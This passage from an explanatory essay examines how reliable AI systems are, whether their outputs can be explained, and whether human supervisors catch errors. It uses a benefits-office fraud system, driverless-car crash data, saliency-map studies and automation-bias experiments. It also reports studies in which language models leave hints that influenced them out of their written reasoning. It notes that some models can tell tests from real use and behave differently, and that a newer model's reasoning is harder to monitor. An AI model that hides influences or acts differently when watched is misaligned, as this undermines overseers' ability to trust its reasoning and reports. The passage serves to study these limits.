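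Separate protection can also be used with learned systems, and it can greatly reduce how reliable they have to be. Littlewood and Strigini cite UK nuclear guidelines under which engineers may never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Suppose a plant needs an emergency shutdown once every ten years. A shutdown system that fails once in 10,000 demands would leave the plant unprotected about once in 100,000 years. Engineers can test for a rate of one failure in 10,000 demands with about 30,000 failure-free trials, but they could never test the whole plant for 100,000 years.

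### Driverless cars

Driverless cars show what large-scale testing can achieve, because companies can count the miles driven and compare the cars with human drivers. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to safety* how many miles this comparison would take. Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, driverless cars would need to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

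The table gives their results for other questions and for less serious outcomes, all at 95% confidence. The last row also requires an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real.

| What the test should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, if the cars have no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
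| The cars' rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles | 51 million miles |
| Rate lower than for human drivers, if the true improvement is 20% | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

A larger improvement is easier to detect. If driverless cars in fact caused 80% fewer deaths, about 580 million miles would be enough to meet the standard in the last row.

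Fleets have since grown much larger than Kalra and Paddock assumed. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), the robotaxi company Waymo reported 170.7 million miles without a human driver by December 2025 and passed 200 million in February 2026. That mileage is enough to compare crashes and injuries.

The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano and colleagues, covers 56.7 million of these miles. It compares Waymo's cars with human drivers, using police-reported crashes and state mileage records, and divides the crashes into eleven types. Human Progress reports reductions in injury crashes of 96% at intersections, 93% for single-vehicle crashes, 92% for pedestrians, and 82% each for cyclists and motorcyclists.

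Kusano works for Waymo, so an independent check is valuable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, published one in July 2026. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* compares about 50 million driverless miles in four cities between 2021 and 2024 with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same places. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

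Such comparisons depend on how researchers count crashes. People fail to report around half of all crashes, while the companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage. The IIHS researchers therefore kept only the crashes they judged a reasonable person would have reported, which were 22% of the 736 they had from all companies. They could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because the other companies did not publish their mileage.

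The comparison group matters too, because human drivers include people who are drunk or tired and people in old cars without modern safety features. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* describes a separate analysis of insurance claims that tried to account for the age of the cars. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars, so the age of human-driven cars explains little of the difference.

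Deaths are still too rare for a firm conclusion. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US rate in 2022 at 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have about an even chance of covering the 50 million miles in the IIHS study without a death. They would have about a 7% chance of covering 200 million miles without one, so a record of no deaths over Waymo's first 200 million miles would just miss the 95% standard. The national rate also includes rural roads and motorways, so it is only a rough benchmark for city taxis.

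Waymo reports that its driverless cars have 0.01 crashes with serious or fatal injuries per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers, though these figures are not peer-reviewed. The difference is so large that the cars probably also cause fewer deaths. This assumes that their serious crashes are about as likely to be fatal as those involving human drivers.

Testing can show that a system is unreliable much faster than it can prove that one is reliable. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track. It had only 6 of the 14 driving skills tested and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. The tests also uncovered previously unknown dangerous situations. A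 few thousand miles are enough to reject a system like this, but a system that passed would still need a long record on real roads to prove its reliability.

### Why general-purpose models are harder to test

The rule of three holds only if the trials are independent and resemble real use, and if testers recognise failures. Its result also applies only to the system they tested. A robotaxi company can come fairly close to meeting these conditions, because its cars do one job in a few cities and a crash is usually obvious. The conditions are much harder to meet for a general-purpose language model.

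A model that drafts letters, answers legal questions and edits databases has no single population of tasks from which to draw test cases. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a product's reliability is always specific to its environment, and that test results from one environment can't predict its reliability in another. If the benefits office tests an agent on typed forms in English, the bound does not cover handwritten letters or forms in Polish. Distribution shift can also make a representative test unrepresentative a year later.

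A language model's failures also tend to cluster. Suppose the office runs its agent 50 times on each of 100 cases and sees no mistakes. If it counts 5,000 trials, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.06% on the failure rate. But if the agent always succeeds or always fails on a given case, the repeated runs add no evidence, so the office has only 100 trials and the bound is 3%. Clustering also makes failures worse in use, because an agent that misreads a new form may misread it for every claimant who submits it.

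Errors in a test's marking key also limit what the test can prove. If 20 of the 1,000 answers in the key are wrong, a perfect model scores 98%, so the score cannot show an error rate below 2%. A model that scores 100% has given 20 wrong answers, perhaps because it learned the key during training. Testers can recheck every answer that disagrees with the key, but they will miss wrong answers that match it. The Princeton researchers left out many of the airline tasks because of errors in the benchmark.

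Updates also make reliability harder to prove, because evidence about one version may not hold for the next. Suppose the office wants to rule out an error rate of 1 in 10,000. If its staff can check 500 outputs a day, they need 60 working days, or about three months. If the provider replaces the model every two months, they will never finish testing a version before it is replaced. Pan and colleagues recommend that an organisation record every change to the model, its instructions, its tools or its workflow, and retest whatever the change may affect. A new model may require retesting everything.

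The office can save time by keeping a fixed set of cases and rerunning it after each update. But if the developer tunes the model on those cases, good results on them no longer indicate how the model will do on others. Even a small repair needs new evidence, because it may introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini think the only way to become confident in a repair is to run the software for a long time without a failure.

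Some models can also distinguish tests from real use and may behave differently in each, so even a large, realistic test could give misleading results.

### What testing can support

Testing can support a reliability claim that has clear limits. Pan and colleagues argue that such a claim needs a definition of failure, a description of the conditions of use, and evidence. For example, the benefits office might claim, at 95% confidence, that version 4 of its agent enters the wrong bank details in fewer than 1 in 1,000 updates requested through the online form. Staff could support this by checking 3,000 updates drawn at random from last month's requests and finding no wrong bank details. The claim does not cover version 5, requests by letter or any other kind of mistake. Whether 1 in 1,000 is low enough is a separate decision.

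The office then has to keep checking. If staff examine 300 random updates each month, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake in a month when the error rate is 1%, but only about a 26% chance when it is 0.1%. Ten months without a mistake in the sample would together support a claim that the rate is below 0.1%, provided that neither the agent nor its work has changed. The sample has to be random because complaints reveal only some errors. A claimant whose payment doesn't arrive will probably call, but one who is paid too much may not. The office also has to count the agent's updates so that it can turn reported mistakes into a rate. The IIHS researchers couldn't do this for crashes because they had reports from several companies but no mileage.

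Kalra and Paddock recommend that regulators learn in a similar way, by running pilot projects and scheduling reviews so that they can change safety requirements as evidence arrives. This approach suits failures that an organisation can notice and repair, such as a payment to the wrong account. It works much less well for failures that are both rare and irreversible, because the first evidence of a problem may be a disaster.

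## Can an output be explained, and does it matter if the system is accurate?

Testing can show how often a system is wrong without showing why it produced a particular output. Suppose the benefits office's fraud system flags a claim. The claimant asks why because she wants to know what she can dispute. The caseworker wants to know whether the flag is a mistake, and the engineer who maintains the system wants to know whether it has learned something false. Whether they can get an answer depends partly on what makes the system opaque.

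### Secrecy, expertise and scale

Jenna Burrell's 2016 article *How the machine thinks* distinguishes three forms of opacity. A company or government may keep a system secret. The people it affects may lack the technical knowledge to understand it. Or a machine-learning algorithm may work in a way, and at a scale, that even an expert with full access cannot follow.

These forms of opacity call for different remedies. If the vendor keeps its formula secret, the office can insist on disclosure before it signs the contract. If the claimant can't read a statistical formula, an adviser can explain it to her. Neither remedy helps when the opacity comes from the model's scale. DeepSeek has published all 671 billion weights of its model DeepSeek-R1, but nobody can read through them and work out why the model gave a certain answer.

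*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) uses the term "black box" both for models that are too complicated for people to understand and for proprietary ones, which blurs the difference between them. The paper describes how Google replaced the US Environmental Protection Agency's air quality index with an outside company's proprietary model during the 2018 California wildfires. People who wanted to know whether the air was safe could not check the calculation, even if it was simple.

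### Four kinds of explanation

An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually produced the output, not just a plausible cause. There are four main ways to look for a faithful explanation.

- Use a readable model. The office can choose a model that a person can follow from start to finish, such as a points score or a short list of rules.
- Calculate feature attributions. A separate program gives each input (or "feature") a number for its contribution to the output. When the inputs are the pixels of an image, the result is a heatmap called a saliency map.
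- Read the model's written reasoning. Many language models generate a series of steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer.
- Analyse internal activations. Researchers study the numbers that a network computes on the way to its output and look for patterns that correspond to concepts or decisions.

A readable model needs no separate explanation that might be unfaithful, but it has to be small enough to follow. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,000 people to work out what models would predict and how the prediction would change if an input changed. Researchers usually consider all the types of model tested readable, but people made more mistakes as the number of operations in the calculation grew. A list of 500 rules may therefore be too long to follow in practice.

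### Do feature attributions describe the model?

If an explanation describes what a model has learned, it should change when the model loses that learning. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* to test several popular saliency methods. In one test, they replaced the weights of a trained image classifier with random numbers, layer by layer. In another, they trained a network on shuffled image labels, which it could only memorise, and compared its saliency maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

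Two methods, Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM, failed because their maps stayed almost the same even when all the weights were random. GradCAM and plain gradients, which measure how much the output changes when each pixel changes slightly, passed both tests. The maps that failed could still look convincing because they traced the outline of the object in the picture. An edge detector, a simple program with no trained model, produces very similar images. A doctor who saw a tumour outlined on such a map might conclude that the network had based its diagnosis on the tumour, but the map would have outlined it regardless of what the network used.

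Passing these tests shows that an attribution depends on the model, but people can still draw false conclusions from it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two of the most common methods, both have a property called completeness. The contributions φ of the p features add up to the difference between the output for this case, f(x), and the average output for a set of comparison cases:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₚ = f(x) − average f

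Suppose a fraud score depends only on the amount claimed, and the average score for past claims is 5%. The score peaks at 60% for claims of €900 and falls to 40% at €950. For a claim of €950, a complete attribution method must attribute 40 − 5 = 35 percentage points to the amount. The claimant may infer that claiming a little less would have lowered her score, but at €900 it would have been 60%. The attribution correctly compares her score with the average, but it doesn't show how a slightly smaller claim would have changed her score.

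Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem is general. Their theorem covers methods that are complete and also linear, which means that if a model simply adds up separate effects, the attribution for each feature depends only on its own effect. Suppose someone sees only the attributions and wants to tell whether raising a feature raises the output. If the model could be anything that an ordinary neural network can represent, then for any way of reading the attributions,

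sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Sensitivity is the reader's chance of recognising a model that has the behaviour in question, and specificity is the chance of recognising one that does not, each for the model on which the reader does worst. The attributions guarantee nothing better than a guess, because someone who ignores them and answers "yes" with probability q has a sensitivity of q and a specificity of 1 − q, which also add up to 1.

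This is a worst-case result, and real models might be easier to interpret. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They used attributions to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether small changes in the feature affected the output at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. Methods that consider only small changes around the case, such as plain gradients, sometimes did much better on tabular data but not on images. All the methods are correct when the model is linear, meaning each feature has a constant effect.

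A more reliable approach is to change the input and run the system again. Suppose the claimant asks whether the number of days she spent abroad affects her score. The office can vary that number over a range of width δ and see whether the score moves. Let ε be the smallest change in the score that matters, and L the most that the score can change per day. If the score moves by ε somewhere in the range, it must also differ from its original value over a stretch of about 2ε/L around that point, since it can't jump there and back. A random trial therefore lands in the stretch with a probability of about 2ε/(Lδ), and n trials find the effect with probability

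1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

If the stretch covers a tenth of the range, 30 trials will find it about 96% of the time. The office can do this with a model of any size, since it only has to run the model, but a claimant cannot if the system is secret.

Attributions raise a further difficulty when two features carry nearly the same information. Suppose the office has each claimant's income from both a tax record and a bank statement. Two fraud models could be equally accurate even though one relies mainly on the tax record and the other on the bank statement. A faithful ranking of features must put the tax record higher for the first model and the bank statement higher for the second, but a ranking that stays stable across retraining must give the same order for both. No ranking method can be both faithful and stable unless it leaves the two features unranked. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026)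 gives a computer-checked proof of a general version of this result. Retraining the system could therefore change the "main reason" a claimant is given without changing the system's accuracy.

### Does a language model's written reasoning show how it reached an answer?

A model's written reasoning can leave out something that influenced its answer, even though such reasoning looks like the most natural kind of explanation. Researchers test for this by planting a hint. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint said that a Stanford professor favoured the answer, another that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation, and a third that it came from unauthorised access to the answer key. A fourth presented it as the answer in the question's metadata, and a fifth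 as the answer in an automatic grading system. The sixth used no text and moved the wrong answer to position A.

Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched from its original answer to the hinted one. This happened 10,276 times with the five written hints. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged that the answer depended on the hint. A second procedure searched for telling phrases and passed unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

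| Model | Hint acknowledged, according to phrase search and panel | Hint acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 98% | 90% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 96% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95% | 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95% | 85% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 91% | 73% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 80% | 57% |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 75% | 63% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 72% | 81% |
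| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 67% | 61% |
| QwQ-32B | 67% | 56% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37% | 40% |

Overall, the reasoning left out the hint in about 30% of the cases that Claude Sonnet 4 judged. The acknowledgment rate was lowest for the supposed earlier answer (35.5%) and next lowest for the professor's opinion (53.9%), compared with 79.4% for the stolen answer key. Larger models did not consistently have higher acknowledgment rates than smaller ones.

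The exact percentages deserve little weight. Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh by one procedure and first by the other. Young also found a much higher rate for DeepSeek-R1 than the 39% reported by Chen and colleagues, whose design he adapted. He suggests that his hints were more explicit, his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgment, and the model may have changed. Some switches may also have been ordinary run-to-run variation unrelated to the hint. But every model left out some influences by either measure.

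The final answer shows much less of what influenced the model than the reasoning does. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts referred to the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. If the benefits office used such a model to draft its decisions and sent claimants only the final text, claimants would usually not learn of an influence visible in the reasoning.

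Models can also give unfaithful reasoning when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions on ordinary questions, such as a model giving the same answer to two logically opposed questions and justifying each with a different argument. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful. The problem may be growing in some of the most capable systems, since OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

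A model's written reasoning can still be useful to a supervisor. If it mentions a stolen answer key, the supervisor has a good reason to investigate. But if it mentions nothing suspicious, the supervisor learns much less, because the model may have left out something that influenced it.

### Reading a model's internal activations

Researchers can also bypass the text and study the network's internal activations. For example, they can train a probe, a small classifier that tries to detect a property, such as whether a question has an answer, from the activations alone. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the network, but the network may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations and see whether the output changes as expected.

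In 2024, Anthropic researchers found a pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active when the text concerned the Golden Gate Bridge. When they amplified it, the model began mentioning the bridge in unrelated conversations and claiming to be the bridge. In a similar test, Nguyen and colleagues amplified the components that seemed to promote abstaining, and the models abstained more often. Results like these are better evidence that an explanation is faithful than a plausible description is, because a wrong explanation would probably have predicted the wrong result.

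These explanations are still partial, since each covers only one pattern or one kind of choice. A claimant who asks why a model drafted a refusal needs to know everything that mattered in her case, and the few components that are well understood may not include what decided it.

### The case for relying on accuracy

Some philosophers think the demand for explanations is misplaced. In a 2019 article, Alex John London argued that doctors should care more about whether a diagnostic system is accurate than about whether they can explain it. Medicine already relies on treatments with unknown mechanisms, such as lithium, because evidence shows that they work, while medical theories have often been incomplete or wrong. If a hospital rejected a more accurate system in favour of one it could explain, more patients would be misdiagnosed.

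A clear and plausible explanation can mislead, as one did in medicine in the 1980s. Doctors gave the drugs encainide and flecainide to people who had survived heart attacks because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, a known warning sign of sudden death. Doctors learned that the drugs were killing people only when a randomised trial found that more patients died on them than on a placebo.

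Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue in "Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?" that people can be justified in believing an output nobody can explain if it comes from a reliable process. People can judge a process from outside by how well it performs in tests, whether its results hold up when conditions change, its past successes and failures, and what experts know about the field. But Durán and Jongsma do not think a justified belief settles what a doctor should do. She may be justified in believing that a treatment would prolong a patient's life and still need to ask whether the patient wants it.

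Another argument is that people are opaque too. Zerilli and colleagues (2019) suggest that critics hold AI systems to a higher standard than human decision-makers, whose brains nobody can inspect either. People can also explain their own choices inaccurately. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977 how shoppers comparing four identical pairs of stockings strongly favoured the pair on the far right. None mentioned its position when asked for their reasons.

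No caseworker could fully explain how she reaches her decisions, so comparing AI systems with people is a good reply to anyone who demands a complete account of how a system works. It is a weaker defence of giving no reasons at all. When a caseworker gives a reason, her manager can check it against the file and expect her to apply it to the next claimant. A model's stated reason may have no effect on how it decides the next claim. If one model decides every claim in the country, a hidden bias may also affect all of them, whereas a caseworker's bias affects only the claims she handles.

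### Pneumonia, asthma and misleading accuracy

The best-known argument for readable models comes from a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. A neural network gave the most accurate predictions. But a model made of readable rules had learned a rule from the same data that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

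Patients with asthma did die less often, because hospitals treated them as emergencies and often sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that sent them home because of the prediction would have withheld the care that was keeping them alive. The researchers decided against using the neural network because it had probably learned the same pattern and might have learned others that nobody would find.

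Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem in 2015 with a more accurate kind of readable model. It adds up separate contributions from each fact about the patient and from some pairs of facts, and doctors can view each contribution as a graph. The asthma effect appeared again, but this time the doctors could see it and remove or correct it without rebuilding the rest of the model.

A larger test on similar records would not have exposed the problem. The test patients with asthma would also have received emergency care and survived, so the model would have scored well. Its predictions were accurate under the hospitals' existing practice, but the system was meant to change that practice.

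This weakens the comparison with medicines. Researchers test a drug by giving it to patients and recording what happens, so the trial measures the effect of the treatment. A prediction system tested only on past records has not passed an equivalent test. Someone who thinks accuracy is enough can reply that hospitals should test the system by letting it guide care, as the Swedish breast-screening trial did. Such a trial would probably have revealed the asthma problem, but only after some patients had come to harm, whereas doctors who could read the model found it without putting anyone at risk.

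### Do readable models cost accuracy?

The main reason to use an opaque model for decisions about people is that it may be more accurate than a readable one. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that organisations should build readable models from the start instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. In her view, a separate explanation can't be completely faithful to the original model, because an explanation that was would reproduce the model and make the original unnecessary. She also argues that simple models often do about as well as complex ones on data in tables with meaningful columns, such as age or number of missed payments. One of her examples is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. A few rules based on age, sex and past offences predict rearrest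 about as accurately.

The Fragile Families Challenge, where a four-variable regression came close to the best machine-learning methods, supports her view. But the result depends on the problem. *The Price of Interpretability* (Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues, 2019) defines how readable a model is by the steps needed to build it, which lets a developer calculate how much accuracy is lost with each gain in simplicity. The loss is likely to be much larger for photographs, speech and free text, where single pixels or words mean little and the best systems are large neural networks. An office that screens claims from a table of facts can reasonably be expected to try a readable model first, but one that wants a system to summarise handwritten letters may have no readable alternative of similar quality.

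### Reasons for the people affected

A person can be owed an explanation of a decision about them even if the system that made it is accurate on average. Kate Vredenburgh's 2022 article "The Right to Explanation" bases this claim on what she calls informed self-advocacy. People need to understand the rules that institutions apply to them so that they can plan their lives around those rules and object when an institution makes a mistake or treats them unfairly.

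A high accuracy rate doesn't help a person correct a mistaken decision or respond to a correct one. Suppose a benefits office stops a woman's payment because its records list her as having a job that belongs to someone with the same name. If its letter gives this reason, she can send proof and get the payment back, but if it says only that the system is 95% accurate, she doesn't know what to prove. If the office instead found correctly that she works more hours than the benefit allows, she needs to know the limit so that she can decide whether to work less.

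A benefits claimant is entitled to the reasons for the decision, which may differ from the reasons for the system's output. If a caseworker investigates a flagged claim and finds an undeclared payslip, the payslip is the reason for stopping the payment, and the claimant can dispute it without knowing anything about the fraud model. The model's opacity still matters if she objects to having been investigated, for instance because she suspects that the system picks out people from her neighbourhood. If the office stops payments on a flag alone, the decision can only be explained by explaining how the model produced the flag.

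### Do explanations help people spot errors?

The caseworker instead needs to decide whether to accept the output in front of her. Experiments have mostly failed to find that explanations help people reject bad outputs and accept good ones, although many expect them to.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some participants saw the model's formula, while others saw only its predictions. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so only the model's presentation could make a difference.

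People who saw the two-fact formula were much better at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-fact model as a black box, even though most would have done better to copy the model. One unusual apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its estimate was far too high. Surprisingly, people who could see the formula, including that $350,000, corrected the estimate less than people who could not.

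The researchers suspected that the formula had distracted people from the apartment. In their third experiment, participants made their own estimates before they saw the model, and those who then saw the formula were better at correcting its mistakes than people in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants received a note saying the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. The novelty filters described by Hendrickx and colleagues could produce such notes automatically.

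*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out a flaw in earlier studies that had found a benefit from explanations. In those studies the AI system was much more accurate than the people. In one, people alone identified 51% of fake hotel reviews correctly, the system 87%, and the two together 75%. Anything that made people agree with the system more often would have raised their score, whether or not it helped them judge. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the system were about equally good, and recruited 1,626 people to classify beer and book reviews as positive or negative or to answer questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test.

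People who saw the system's answer and its confidence did better than either people or the system alone. On beer reviews they were right 89% of the time, compared with 84% for the system. Adding an explanation made no significant difference on any of the tasks. In the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, explaining the system's chosen answer made people more accurate when the answer was right but less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Explanations written by a person worked no better than automatic ones.

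Newer systems can explain their outputs in ordinary language, but this has not solved the problem. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to predict whether someone earned more than a certain income or whether a student had passed a course. All of them saw predictions from GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. Some also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations made people follow the predictions more often, including the wrong ones, and did not measurably change how often people were right.

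Explanations do not always make people more accurate. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared visual puzzles with LSAT questions. In one study of the puzzles, 27 people answered alone, then saw the AI system's answer, and then saw an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37% to 50% after they saw the answer and was 49% after the explanation, although the explanation made them more confident. A separate study with 100 people also found no significant benefit from explanations on the puzzles.

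The LSAT results were very different. Eighty people, in four groups of 20, answered ten questions with advice from ChatGPT-5, which was right on six and wrong on four.

| What people saw besides the system's answer | Followed right advice | Corrected wrong advice | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| The system's probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
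| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| The language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The language model's explanations helped people accept right answers and reject wrong ones, and only the group that saw them did better than the system's own 60%. The groups were small, so the size of the effect is uncertain, and people still left more than half of the wrong answers uncorrected.

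The exception probably arises because a reader can check an argument about an LSAT question. The question contains all the necessary information, so a careful reader can notice if a step doesn't follow. By contrast, an explanation of why a student will probably fail may mention poor attendance and little study time. Both facts may be true and relevant, and the student may still pass. The expert explanations in the table came from Bansal and colleagues, who wrote convincing arguments even for the wrong options. They also condensed the explanations to two sentences at most, which leaves a reader little to check.

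For the benefits office, this suggests that an explanation should point the caseworker to evidence. "This claim resembles past frauds" may persuade her, but it gives her nothing to examine. She can verify "The rent on page 2 is €200 higher than the rent in the lease" in a minute, and it is useful even if the system did not use it in its calculation.

### Which purposes need an explanation?

Predicting how often a system will fail does not require an explanation of its outputs. The office can estimate the error rate from a random sample of checked cases, and confidence scores or a separate assessor can help predict which cases will go wrong. These methods work equally well for readable and opaque models. They assume the office tests the system the way it plans to use it, and the pneumonia project shows how easily that assumption can fail.

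Explanations are most valuable for finding such faults. The engineer can spend days on a model, consult specialists and test each suspicion by changing inputs, whereas a caseworker may have two minutes for each claim. This difference may explain why the pneumonia project and the apartment experiments seem to conflict. A specialist who reviews the formula before anyone uses it might well ask why a third bathroom adds $350,000 to a one-bedroom flat, but people estimating one price after another mostly did not. To help find faults, an explanation has to be faithful, because an engineer who trusts a misleading saliency map may approve a model she should have rejected.

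To contest a decision, a claimant also needs reasons that faithfully describe how it was made. She needs to know which facts and rules led to the decision in her case, and whether a different fact would have changed it, but the office doesn't have to explain the whole model. The office can provide these reasons by using a readable model, or by having a caseworker make an independent finding based on evidence the caseworker can cite. If the office can do neither, even a very accurate system is a poor basis for stopping someone's payments.

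## Do human supervisors catch the errors?

Organisations often respond to worries about error and opacity by having a person check the system's outputs. If a caseworker investigates each flag before the benefits office stops a payment, she can clear honest claimants and give reasons for the decisions she upholds. But she may also miss wrong flags or overturn correct ones.

### What a supervisor has to do

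A caseworker corrects a wrong flag only if she gets through four steps. She has to notice that the flag may be wrong. She has to know better than the system, which usually takes evidence the system did not have, such as a call to the claimant's employer. She needs the time to get this evidence and the authority to overrule the flag. Then she has to act on what she finds, even if her manager judges her by how many files she closes. If she gets through each step 88% of the time, she corrects only about 60% of the wrong flags (0.88⁴ ≈ 0.60).

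Suppose the office's caseworkers reverse 60% of the 495 wrong flags but also wrongly clear 20% of the 95 claimants whom the system correctly flagged.

| | Fraudulent claims | Honest claims |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the system | 95 | 495 |
| Cleared by a caseworker | 19 | 297 |
| Still accused | 76 | 198 |

The review cuts the number of wrong outcomes among the 10,000 claims from 500 to 222. Both totals include the five frauds that the system never flagged. But the office still accuses 198 honest people, and it misses 19 more frauds than it would without the review. Only 28% of the people it accuses are fraudulent, up from 16% without the review. For half of the accusations to be right, caseworkers would have to reverse about 85% of the wrong flags while mistakenly clearing the same share of frauds as now.

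The 222 wrong outcomes are the residual error, the errors that remain after human supervision has done its work. Supervision can also increase the number of errors. Let e be the share of outputs that are wrong, d the share of wrong outputs that the supervisor corrects, and f the share of right outputs that she wrongly overturns. Supervision reduces the number of errors only if

e × d > (1 − e) × f

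About 84% of the flags are wrong, so caseworkers have many errors to correct and few correct flags to overturn by mistake. Only five of the 9,410 unflagged claims are fraudulent. If caseworkers reviewed all of these and wrongly stopped one honest claim in 1,000, they would create about nine new errors and correct five at most. The formula counts all errors equally, so an office that considers a false accusation worse than a missed fraud would have to give false accusations more weight.

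### Why people accept wrong suggestions

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong, makes supervisors less likely to notice errors. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on how this bias affects radiologists with different amounts of experience. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, describes the design. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast scan looks. For each scan they saw a suggested rating, which they believed came from a new AI product but which the researchers had chosen. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the radiologists' trust in the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

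| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time. The experiment is good evidence that experts are susceptible to automation bias, but it does not show how often the bias causes errors in hospitals. Sánchez points out that the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's treatment depended on the ratings. The table also compares wrong suggestions with right ones, so part of the gap may be due to the right suggestions helping.

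Experience gave more protection in a smaller experiment. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on 20 brain scans, once with an AI system and once without. On some scans, the system marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers saw nothing remarkable in 19 of 30 readings of these scans without the system, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers saw nothing remarkable in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the system.

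Supervisors can also overlook a problem because the system has not flagged it. Sánchez reports an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI system missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the system to 39% with it. The study was small and deliberately included many such cases. If the effect occurs in the benefits office, a caseworker may be less likely to spot a forged payslip in an unflagged file than if the office had no system.

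People defer to human experts as well as to machines. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, physicians received the same incorrect advice, which they believed came from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

Warning people about the problem may not be enough. One trial randomly divided 44 physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI, into two equal groups. Those who could consult a language model whose suggestions contained serious errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who received its ordinary suggestions. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may still have reduced the harm.

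### Rare errors and lost skills

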